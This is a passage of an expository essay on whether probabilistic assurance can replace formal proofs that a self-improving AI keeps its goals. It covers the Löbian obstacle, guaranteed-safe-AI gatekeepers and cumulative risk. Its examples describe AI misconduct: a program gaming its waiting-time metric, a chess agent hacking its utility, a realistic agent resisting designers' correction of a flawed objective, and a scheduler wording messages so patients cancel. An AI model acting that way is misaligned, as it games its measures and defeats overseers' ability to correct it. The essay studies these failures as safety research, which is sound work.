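# Probabilistic assurance in place of proofs that an AI's goals stay stable

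## What a proof of stable goals was meant to secure

A self-improving AI system can change its own code or training to become better at its work. Early researchers on the safety of such systems hoped for a *formal proof*, a derivation from stated axioms in which a machine can check every step. Before each rewrite, the system would have to prove that the new version would keep the old one's goals. Researchers now often settle for *probabilistic assurance*, an evidence-backed argument that the chance of a stated failure is below a stated level. Whether this is an adequate replacement depends on what the proof was for.

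Suppose engineers write a program to schedule a hospital's operating theatres. Its objective is to keep patients' waiting time, weighted by urgency, as short as possible. The engineers also let the program rewrite itself, so each version writes the next and hands over to it. A year later, version 1,000 is scheduling the theatres, but the engineers have examined only version 1.

Each handover is a *self-modification*, meaning any change a system makes, or causes to be made, to its own code, parameters, training or successor. A system that picks the training data for its successor is therefore modifying itself, even if its own code does not change. *Goal drift* is a change over time in what a system pursues, away from what its makers meant it to pursue. *Goal stability* is the absence of goal drift across a stated series of modifications, here the 999 that separate version 1 from version 1,000.

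"Stable goals" can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the encoded objective is unchanged, so the lines that define weighted waiting time are the same in version 1,000 as in version 1. Comparing the files settles that. A stronger claim is that the system's behaviour still serves the objective. Suppose version 1 started the clock when a doctor referred the patient, but version 40 starts it when a clerk confirms a booking. The program can now shorten the measured waiting time by delaying confirmation, so its goal has drifted even though the objective's text is the same. The strongest claim is that the outcomes are good, which can be false even without drift. A program that faithfully minimises waiting time might free up operating theatres by sending patients home a day too early, in which case the engineers chose the wrong objective.

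Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, drew a related distinction between technical failure, where the builders misunderstand how their own code works, and philosophical failure, where they build the wrong thing, which would help nobody even if it worked as planned. He thought the two were hard to tell apart in practice, but the distinction is still useful because a proof about code mostly addresses technical failure.

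### Why a system might protect its goals

Yudkowsky reported that people often thought the project must be hopeless, since a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own source code and break any constraint. He answered that this confuses ability with motive. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Similarly, an AI that can change its own goals need not have any reason to do so.

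Stephen Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) made this a general thesis. If a system chooses actions by how well they serve its current goal, replacing that goal scores badly, because a future version with a different goal will do less to achieve the current one. Omohundro concluded that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions (the rules by which they score outcomes) from modification, though he allowed that some exceptional systems will choose to modify theirs. He called this protection a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

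The argument assumes that the system evaluates its options in a particular way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for the cases where it fails. In their model, each action both does something in the world and chooses the policy (the rule for picking actions) or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. This deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do, because if even this agent leaves its goals alone, agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves will too.

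The agent ranks actions by a value of the usual form:

value of an action = expected [ utility of the next step + γ × value of what follows ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The formula leaves open which utility function does the scoring, the present one or the one the agent is about to install. It also leaves open which policy the agent assumes will be acting later on. Everitt and colleagues showed that the answers make all the difference.

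The first kind of agent, called hedonistic, scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. One example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it submit a command, instead of a move, that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Since 1 is the maximum at every step, the optimal policy is to submit the command, after which the program's utility no longer depends on how well it plays. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving this constant score.

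An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present utility function, but it assumes that its present policy will keep acting no matter what successor it installs. It therefore assigns exactly the same value to two actions that differ only in the successor they install. Such an agent has no motive to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and may damage itself by accident.

The third design, the "realistic" agent, evaluates outcomes with its present utility function and assumes that the newly installed policy will choose its later actions. A chess program built this way would rate the command poorly, because its present utility function counts wins and a successor that accepted any position would win fewer games.

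If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by this measure, then every policy the agent later installs will act as well, judged by the original utility function, as the first one would have. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current version chooses optimally by the original function. The agent gives every possible observation some positive probability, so a successor that would act worse after even one of them has a strictly lower expected value. The agent therefore installs a successor that also chooses optimally, and the same argument applies to that successor.

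Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates its consequences and judges them by its current utility function. They prove the "if" part, but concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", given how they define performance. The "only if" part rests on the failure of two alternative designs, which does not prove the claim for all possible designs.

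The conditions are also demanding, because the agent must know what its modifications will do and choose optimally. The result covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later policy may be bad in circumstances that the agent's choices never bring about. The result does not rule out the chess program altering the chessboard software to report wins that never happened, because that changes the agent's input and not its utility function. It also assumes that the original utility function captures what people want.

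When that last assumption is false, stability becomes a problem. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified objective. If the designers meant the objective to improve as the agent learns, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. So the theorem supports the claim that behaviour will keep serving the objective, but this stability makes bad outcomes harder to repair if the objective was wrong at the start.

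### The comparison with verified chips

All of this concerns motive. The hospital program could have every reason to keep its objective and still produce version 40 through an ordinary bug, because it may not know what its own rewrites will do. Yudkowsky asked, "But what if I try to modify myself, and make a mistake?" and took his answer from chip design.

Yudkowsky had in mind chips with 155 million transistors, which a manufacturer cannot patch after selling them. Engineers therefore proved such designs correct, using formal proofs that people guided and machines verified. The method appealed to Yudkowsky because a machine-verified proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. This is not true of proofs that people read. A reader who missed one error in every million steps would miss about ten thousand in a proof of ten billion. Even published proofs have a poor record. The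 essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports that Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, said most of the new results he saw were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong.

A mechanical checker applies the same few rules at every step, so if the rules and the checker are correct, step ten billion is as reliable as the first. The hard part is finding the proof. The engineers chose each intermediate result, a complex theorem-proving program constructed the formal steps leading to it, and a simple verifier checked those steps. People working alone would miss errors, and the program alone would have too many possible steps to search. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might combine both abilities when it modified its own code, and that this was one way it might stay "knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of self-modifications.

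The word "knowably" matters because a system could keep its goals by luck, and nobody would then be entitled to rely on it. Proof was supposed to give grounds for reliance before the rewrite took place, and to be easy to check. Ease of checking remained an attraction after the early research. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto for using proof to control highly capable AI, points out that even an inscrutable system cannot prove a mathematical falsehood. People could therefore demand a safety proof for each action the system recommends and check the proof on simple hardware, without trusting the system that wrote it.

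In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) aimed for a total probability of catastrophe with no significant part that arises anew and independently at each self-modification. He rejected reading the chip comparison as a demand for certainty. Small new risks add up over many rewrites, so he thought statistical testing, such as measuring average performance on a set of test problems, unsuitable for any modification that might cause a catastrophe. One example is a change to code that affects how the system represents or interprets its goals. If a chain of proofs rests on one set of axioms and those axioms are wrong, everything that depends on them may fail, but the thousandth proof adds almost no new risk to the first. He hoped to achieve this only for certain kinds of self-modification and certain stages of development. His hope rested partly on a computer chip being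 a highly deterministic environment. Even in a simplified logical setting, the attempt met the Löbian obstacle, which concerns a system's trust in proofs made by a successor that reasons as it does.

Yudkowsky required the axioms to be true, because consistency alone is not enough. Axioms that give a transistor half its real switching time can still be consistent, and engineers could use them to construct a valid proof that a chip works when it would actually fail.

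### Guarantees, probabilities and flawed arguments

Suppose the hospital asks whether its program will drift over the next thousand rewrites. A guarantee rules out drift as long as the axioms are true. A probability allows for drift and gives the chance of it, say one in ten thousand. *Confidence* is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, including a claim about a probability. If two teams both report one in ten thousand, one after a week of tests and the other after five years of operation, the hospital would be right to treat their reports differently.

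With very small probabilities this stops being a refinement. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that a calculation of this kind contains a mistake is larger than that by an enormous factor. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to take the possibility of a mistake into account. An expert's figure is the probability of failure if the argument behind it is sound. The probability that matters is

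P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that a report on the hospital program claims a risk of one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk is one in a hundred if it does. Then

P(failure) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or about one in a hundred thousand, ten thousand times the risk in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report's authors refined their analysis until the claimed risk fell to one in a trillion, the total would hardly move.

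The two inputs about flaws are guesses. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to have accurate values for them, but argue that crude ones are enough. They also give some reason to think that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not alarmist. One statistical estimate is that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and a flawed paper may never be retracted. It is unclear how well this estimate applies to arguments about software. Machine-checked proofs should be flawed less often than biomedical papers, but a company's safety report on its own product could well be flawed more often.

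An unreliable argument can overstate a middling risk as easily as understate it, but when the claimed figure is one in a billion there is almost no room below it, so nearly any error raises the total. Assurance is still possible under this rule, because a second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose two independent arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the risk stays at 10⁻⁹ as long as either is sound. Both are flawed in only one case in a million, and with the other numbers as before the total falls to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Two teams working from the same mistaken description of the program would not get this benefit, because their arguments would not be independent.

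The same rule applies to a formal proof of goal stability. The proof sets P(failure | argument sound) to zero but leaves the second term unchanged, so the risk in the hospital's case would still be about one in a hundred thousand. A proof can make a flaw less likely, and Ord and colleagues provide a way to assess by how much. They divide the soundness of an argument into the adequacy of its background theory, the adequacy of the model built on that theory, and the correctness of the calculations. Mechanical checking removes nearly all the risk of a wrong calculation. It does little to ensure the adequacy of the model, which here is the formal description of the program, the machine it runs on and the hospital around it. One of their examples is a simple search routine in Java's standard libraries with a bug that appears only on very large lists and went undetected for nine years. A proof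 about an idealised machine with no limit on the size of numbers could easily have missed it. Mechanical checking also does nothing to test the theory, in this case the assumption that the system pursues whatever its utility function encodes. Version 40 would have passed even a perfect checker if the specification had said that waiting begins with the booking.

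## Why proof could not carry the whole claim

The early plan required a system to prove each rewrite safe before making it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that such a system has trouble approving even a close copy of itself. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves successors much like itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The Löbian obstacle, named after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, stops a straightforward proof-based agent from tiling. It arises in the mathematics itself, whether or not the axioms describe a real machine.

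### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worked through the obstacle for a simple design. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Their agent has a fallback policy, which could be as dull as "do nothing", and a clever component called the suggester, which nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action together with a formal proof that

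expected utility of the proposed action ≥ expected utility of the fallback action

The agent checks whether the proof is valid in a proof system, T. If it is, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it uses its fallback policy. Anyone who believes that T proves only true things can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

Now suppose that the proposed action is a rewrite, and that the successor has the same design and also uses T. The agent needs a proof that the successor will do at least as well as the fallback. It cannot get one by working out everything the successor will do, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart. Researchers at MIRI call this the Vingean principle, and it is the starting point of *Vingean Reflection*, a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced.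 What the agent can learn from the successor's code is more abstract. The successor will either fall back or take an action that T proves to be at least as good as falling back. To finish the argument, the agent needs one more step:

if T proves that an action is good enough, then the action is good enough

People who trust T take this step from provability to truth without noticing it, but T cannot prove that the step is valid for every statement. If it could, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T also proves that 0 is not 1, it would follow in T that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

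By Löb's theorem, for any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. So if T could prove that its own proofs about which actions beat the successor's fallback are correct, it would prove that every action does, however terrible, and the agent could justify anything. If T is standard set theory (ZFC), which mathematicians generally believe is consistent, it cannot prove that those proofs are correct, so the agent cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously safe rewrite.

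Adding the missing trust as an axiom can lead an agent to put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares showed this with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same situation at the next step, with the same code. An agent that trusts its successor reasons that if it waits, the successor will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons identically, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent without this trust cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle therefore blocks some bad reasoning along with the good, and a solution has to allow the good reasoning while still blocking the bad.

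Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed one workaround, which uses a tower of proof systems. T₀ is ordinary set theory, T₁ adds axioms under which T₀'s proofs are trustworthy, T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite this way. The hospital program from the previous section would have to start at T₉₉₉ to reach version 1,000, so someone would have to limit the number of rewrites in advance, and each version could prove less than the one before.

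Fallenstein and Soares thought another result more promising. There is an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each one trusts the next on claims that something holds at every time step, provided that a computer can check each step. "Up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world" has this form in a computable environment. "Someone eventually presses the button" does not, because no finite amount of waiting could refute it. For claims of this form, an agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites. The result extends to comparisons of total utility if the agent discounts the future and its utilities are computable.

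Proofs of goal stability therefore remain possible despite the obstacle, even over an unlimited series of rewrites, but extending them to more realistic agents remained an unsolved problem. *Tiling Agents* offers only what its abstract calls "a very crude extension to probabilistic environments". A theorem still holds when an agent learns more, but new evidence may lower a probability from 99% to 10%, so an approval that looked sound may no longer look sound. An agent with limited computing power also cannot search for the best possible rewrite, and Yudkowsky considered a rule that accepts any rewrite above some threshold too weak. According to the abstract that MIRI published, Fallenstein and Soares themselves thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They defended the research by arguing that proof was the best available formal model of how an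 agent might reason abstractly about its successors.

Probabilistic reasoning lets an agent trust its successor despite Löb's theorem, but somebody still has to show when that trust is justified. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They add that Armstrong did not go on to show that such agents tile, and they sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Such results are needed because a system can be designed to escape the obstacle and still fail. Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed one that used probabilities in place of proofs, and Fallenstein and Soares reported that it fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

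### What a valid proof can leave out

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and the system found a valid proof for every rewrite, its goals might still change. Cryptographers have long known that a system with a valid security proof can be insecure, and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, drew on their experience in a 2013 article, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could invert his encryption system only by factoring a very large number. People called the system "provably secure", although nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

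The specification also left something out. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricked the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice would find the system much easier to break. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of the RSA encryption system by studying the error messages it returned after failed attempts. In both cases the attacker used information that the formal requirements had not covered. The hospital's specification could have the same gap. It might forbid the program to move an urgent patient down the list but not cover the program's messages to patients. A later version of the program could then shorten the list by wording those messages so that more people cancel. Muehlhauser expected this problem to be much worse for an AI's goals than for encryption, because specifying what people value involves philosophy, which he thought humans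 do badly.

A formal model of the machine can also omit facts about its hardware. A computer uses power and gives off radiation as it encrypts, and attackers have broken some systems by statistically analyzing those signals. A proof may describe the encryption algorithm perfectly but leave out these physical effects.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021. They used it to show that bugs in the lander's code would not make its software fail. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the total risk of failure to software, which would leave about 80% in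 place even if the software were perfect. These figures are rough because they come from a small and varied set of missions, but they give an idea of how much risk a proof about code can leave out.

Security proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues presented a digital signature scheme called OMS, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later another team showed that it was easy to break. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed. A mechanical checker would very probably have rejected the faulty step, but it would have accepted Rabin's specification.

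With trained neural networks, it is difficult even to state what should be proved, a problem that cryptographers did not face. Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, quotes Yudkowsky's description of the theorem he wanted, which would show that the AI will try to maximise "this goal function given its beliefs" and will preserve this whole property as it modifies itself. Stating such a theorem requires identifying the goal function and the beliefs. The programmers of a traditional chess program can do that because they wrote the function that scores positions. A neural network consists of a great many numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs score well, and no known subset of them is the goal that the theorem would have to describe.

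Mathematicians can still prove things about a network, because it computes a definite function. They might prove that a network controlling a valve never orders it to open beyond a limit for any input in a certain range. *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 research plan by Ammann, describes a more ambitious method for controllers of physical systems such as power grids. Proving directly that the network keeps the grid stable may be too difficult. Engineers can instead train a second function that gives every state of the grid a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If they can verify that the controller always makes this number fall until the grid reaches its safe state, the grid must settle there. Finding a suitable function is hard, but checking it is much easier. The resulting guarantee is about how the grid behaves in a model, and it would hold equally for two networks with quite different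 goals, as long as both kept the number falling.

Muehlhauser's article suggests a partial solution, in which an early general AI might have several layers, with only the top control layer made simple enough for proof. That helps if the top layer governs what the system does. If a trained network below it writes the plans and also describes their consequences, the top layer can check the plans only against those descriptions.

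None of these cases refutes Muehlhauser, who used the cryptographic ones to warn against the phrase "provably Friendly". He thought the purpose of proof was to give more confidence than people could otherwise have, and he called it a useful complement to testing. But he also held that a design nobody had proved correct "definitely won't work", and he gave no comparable argument for this in the article. He showed that proved systems sometimes fail, and he said that a self-improving AI would be extraordinarily complex and the stakes extraordinarily high. Those are good reasons to want proof, and perhaps to refuse to rely on a system without it, but they do not establish that every unproved system would fail.

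### Proving less

If a proof of the whole claim is out of reach, one can try to prove a smaller claim. Goertzel proposed to limit what the system may change. In his sketch, one program governs the system's actions at any given time, and the system may replace it with a better one. It may also replace the program that searches for candidates and the program that predicts their effects. Three parts never change:

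- a goal evaluator outside the system, which scores each possible future
- a tester, which checks predictors against the system's recorded history
- a metaprogram, which chooses among the candidates

A friend of Goertzel's said that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel then realised that his evaluator already filled this role, which is where the title comes from.

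Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its architecture while it pursued its goal. He assumed that the goal includes preserving the architecture, that the evaluator works correctly and that nobody tampers with the hardware. He got only partway through a proof. The idea has some appeal given the Löbian obstacle, because the system never has to approve a replacement for its own evaluator. People outside the system can make one argument about the fixed parts and apply it to every later version. Others have since made similar suggestions. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, would rather assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm because it may make desirable properties easier to prove. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that we can prove things about self-modifying programs if every modification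 must come with a proof.

But keeping the evaluator fixed does not make it correct. If another system of the same design evaluated the goals, that system would need its own evaluator, and the series has to end somewhere. Goertzel thought that preserving a formally defined goal was probably the easier problem, and that the hard one was building an evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes while keeping the spirit of the original. He admitted that "spirit" is very subjective.

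A different concession is to accept a small and known chance that the checker makes a mistake. Suppose that a program claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, A and B, and to have got C. Repeating the multiplication would be slow. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker check. The checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies B by *r* and A by the result, and compares this with C times *r*. If C is correct, the two always agree. If C is wrong, they agree at most half the time. The reason is that AB − C then has a nonzero entry in some column, and switching the matching entry of *r* between 0 and 1 changes the outcome, so at most one of the two lists can hide the error. After 30 independent rounds, a wrong answer survives with a probability of at most

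(1/2)³⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹

The checker makes the random choices, so the bound holds even if a program is trying to deceive it, provided that the program cannot predict those choices. Computer scientists have built checks of this type for much more general claims. These checks bring back a chance of error at each rewrite, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. But if that chance is one in a billion, 999 rewrites add a total risk of less than one in a million, which would be a very good trade for the hospital. The bound covers only errors in checking, however, so a rewrite that satisfies a bad specification still passes every round.

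### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed compromise keeps the formal proof and puts a probability inside the statement to be proved. David Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as harm in that model, and a verifier that checks a proof connecting the two. The proof shows that

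P(harm, according to the model, if the AI acts as proposed) ≤ a stated bound

Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. A "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world lets through only what comes with a valid proof.

Such a bound is only as reliable as the model it is proved in. Suppose the hospital models emergencies as independent arrivals, two an hour on average. In that model, ten or more arrive in the same hour about once in 21,500 hours, so the hospital can prove a bound of one in 20,000 for any given hour. Suppose also that a coach crashes on the nearby motorway about once a year and sends at least ten people at once. The real chance is then about one in 6,200, more than three times the proved bound, even though the proof contains no mistake. The rule for flawed arguments applies to this bound as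 it did to the hospital's safety report.

Dickson's essay is largely an attack on this approach. He accepts using formal models to get rough estimates of failure rates, but objects to the word "guarantee" for systems that act in the physical world, since no engineered system today has one. Even self-driving cars, on which lives and a lot of money depend, do not come with proofs that they will not crash. Guarantees against the harder threats would need far better models. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 researchers managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The data are missing too. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

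Stephen Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, rather than having to verify whatever systems they happen to find. For example, a biosafety board could list the DNA sequences that a synthesiser is permitted to make. The proof would then have to show only that the machine cannot make any others, not what each sequence would do to a body. Omohundro accepted that directly verifying the large networks behind current AI was unlikely to be practical, so he favoured gatekeepers, which check only the network's output. He also thought that powerful AI would find and exploit any weakness that engineers had not ruled out by proof, so he did not accept difficulty as a reason to skip the work.

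Omohundro has the stronger argument about the synthesiser. A whitelist makes the simulation unnecessary, and a commenter on Dickson's essay similarly complained that the essay attacks a far broader claim than the proposals make. But the whitelist works because the board can write it. A general-purpose AI is useful largely because it does things that nobody listed beforehand, and proving that its actions harm nothing would require a description of everything they might harm. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, makes a similar argument. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

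Dickson also asked how a buyer could know, without taking a machine apart, that it matches the one described in the proof. Ammann, an advocate of formal methods, lists this among the open problems. She expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine very carefully. Dickson likewise expected AI to help with proving theorems but much less with modelling and specification.

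Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple designed. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Dalrymple later cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's tools. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that strand went to tools for modelling and proof.

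In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme had relied partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. In August 2026 the agency moved the programme into a wider funding area without affecting active funding, according to a note on Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). The programme should finish at the end of 2027.

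Cybersecurity is a sensible field to turn to because formal proof has a good record there. In an earlier American military programme, verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. ARIA now takes applications from teams that will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under stated assumptions about the attacker. A proof that such a firewall blocks forbidden traffic holds whatever goals the AI had when it wrote the firewall. People who do not trust the AI can therefore use the proof, but for the same reason they cannot learn from it whether the AI's goals have drifted.

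## How small chances of failure add up over many modifications

A check that goes wrong once in a billion times is safe enough for the hospital program's 999 rewrites, but over a billion rewrites it would probably go wrong at least once. *Cumulative risk* is the chance of at least one failure over a series of modifications, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for proof depended on how fast this risk can grow.

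He put the case most directly in the 2013 discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where he spoke of a billion successive self-modifications. The argument has four premises, and he left the last of them implicit:

- The system will modify itself a very large number of times.
- Each modification carries a fresh chance of corrupting the system's goals.
- That chance does not shrink as the modifications go on.
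- Nothing repairs the goals once a modification has corrupted them.

Let *p* be the chance that a modification corrupts the goals, given that every earlier one left them intact. All *n* modifications then succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is one in ten thousand, the hospital's 999 rewrites carry a total risk of about 9.5%. Over a billion rewrites, even a *p* of 10⁻⁹ gives a total risk of 63%. Keeping that total to 1% would require a *p* of about 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion.

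Yudkowsky thought that people who settled for rough safety measures would never notice how risk adds up over many modifications. Someone might give a plan a 40% chance of working and accept a 60% chance of disaster. But if every modification carried a new risk, the real chance of disaster would be close to 100%, and only someone who held the plan to a higher standard would examine it closely enough to find out.

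The arithmetic is correct, so any disagreement has to be about the premises.

### Counting the modifications

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working in statistics, pointed out in the same discussion that almost any form of learning is a kind of self-modification, so existing AI algorithms modify themselves all the time. By that count, a billion modifications is not unusual. But the risk must be measured per modification of the same kind. Suppose the hospital program adjusts its parameters a million times between one version and the next, and each new version carries a risk of one in ten thousand. The program then makes 999 million adjustments on its way to version 1,000, each with a risk of only about 10⁻¹⁰. The total risk is 9.5% whether it is calculated from versions or adjustments. Combining the risk per version with the number of adjustments would wrongly make failure appear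 certain.

Yudkowsky's worry also covered only modifications that could cause a catastrophe, and nobody in the discussion estimated how many there would be. The figure of a billion is best read as an illustration of what happens when *n* is very large.

### Risks that shrink

One commenter objected that the risk at each step need not be tiny, as long as it falls fast enough. If the chances of critical failure are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total is about 1.1%, however long the series continues. The general rule is that a system has a positive chance of surviving an endless series of modifications exactly when the risks at each step have a finite sum and none of them equals one. (Each risk here is again the chance of failure given survival so far.)

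Even if the risk from each modification falls steadily towards zero, the system may still be bound to fail eventually. Suppose the *k*-th modification has a risk of 1% divided by *k*. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so a system that kept modifying itself for ever would eventually fail. However, the chance that it has failed is only about 19% after a billion modifications, and does not reach one half until roughly 10³⁰. If the *k*-th risk is instead 1% divided by *k*², the chance of failure never exceeds 1.7%. For a system that will make a large but finite number of modifications, the size of the sum over those modifications matters more than whether the infinite sum is finite.

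Another commenter asked how the risks could fall if they were statistically independent. Independent risks can fall, because independent events can have different probabilities, but what would make them fall is a good question. The commenter could imagine people or lesser AIs solving many problems for the system over a long time, but found both the amount of help and the length of time implausible. The commenter also thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could know enough about either to put numbers on them.

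The first commenter answered with the example of the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and later grew fairly reliably. On this view, the "goal" of growth becomes more stable as the economy develops, and a self-improving AI's goals might by default become more stable too. The analogy gives little reason to expect the required fall in the chance of failure. An economy can miss its growth target one year and make up for it the next, and nobody has shown that whatever stabilises an economy would also stabilise the goals of a program that rewrites itself.

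A better candidate is that each version gets better at checking its successor. The improvement could be quite slow. If the first rewrite has a risk of one in ten thousand and every later one is 1% safer than the one before, the total over an endless series is

0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 1%

But the risk could also rise, because later versions may be larger and harder to check, and their rewrites may be more ambitious. The argument needs evidence about which effect is stronger.

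For some kinds of error, engineers can lower the risk with each successive rewrite. Each extra round of the randomised check for multiplication halves the chance of missing a wrong answer. If engineers ran 30 + 2 log₂ *k* rounds, rounded up, at rewrite number *k*, the chance of a miss at that rewrite would be below 10⁻⁹/*k*². The billionth rewrite would need only 90 rounds, and the total chance of a miss over an endless series would stay below two in a billion. This is a simple example of an error budget, a fixed total chance of wrong acceptance that engineers divide among successive decisions. It fully answers Yudkowsky's argument for mistakes in checking, with a modest amount of computation, but not for a bad specification.

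### Risks that many steps share

The formula also gives the wrong answer if the failures are not independent. Suppose an inspector looks at any one of the hospital's 999 rewrites and correctly puts the chance that it corrupts the goals at one in a thousand. If each rewrite could go wrong for its own reasons, the total risk is 63%. But if all the rewrites are safe as long as one assumption about the program is true, and there is one chance in a thousand that it is false, the total risk is 0.1%, and a billion rewrites would not raise it. The inspector's figure for a single rewrite is the same in both cases, so the hospital cannot tell from it which total applies.

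Yudkowsky valued proof because all the proofs share the risk of a bad axiom, so errors do not accumulate from one step to the next. He wanted any method with this property, and wrote that the eventual solution might use no theorems and merely have "logic-like properties".

In practice a system will carry both kinds of risk, and the total is at most the shared risk plus the sum of the fresh ones. If the hospital's shared assumption has one chance in a thousand of being false and each rewrite adds a fresh risk of 10⁻⁹, the total is about 0.1001%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the assumption, so further work on the individual rewrites would barely reduce the total.

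The assumption also has to stay the same. Suppose the engineers assume that staff enter every booking by hand, and the hospital then lets patients book by phone. The engineers need a new assumption, which has its own chance of being false. If they had to replace the assumption a thousand times, with a new risk of one in a thousand each time, the total risk would be back at 63%. How often the system's circumstances change may therefore matter more than how often it rewrites itself.

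### Martingales

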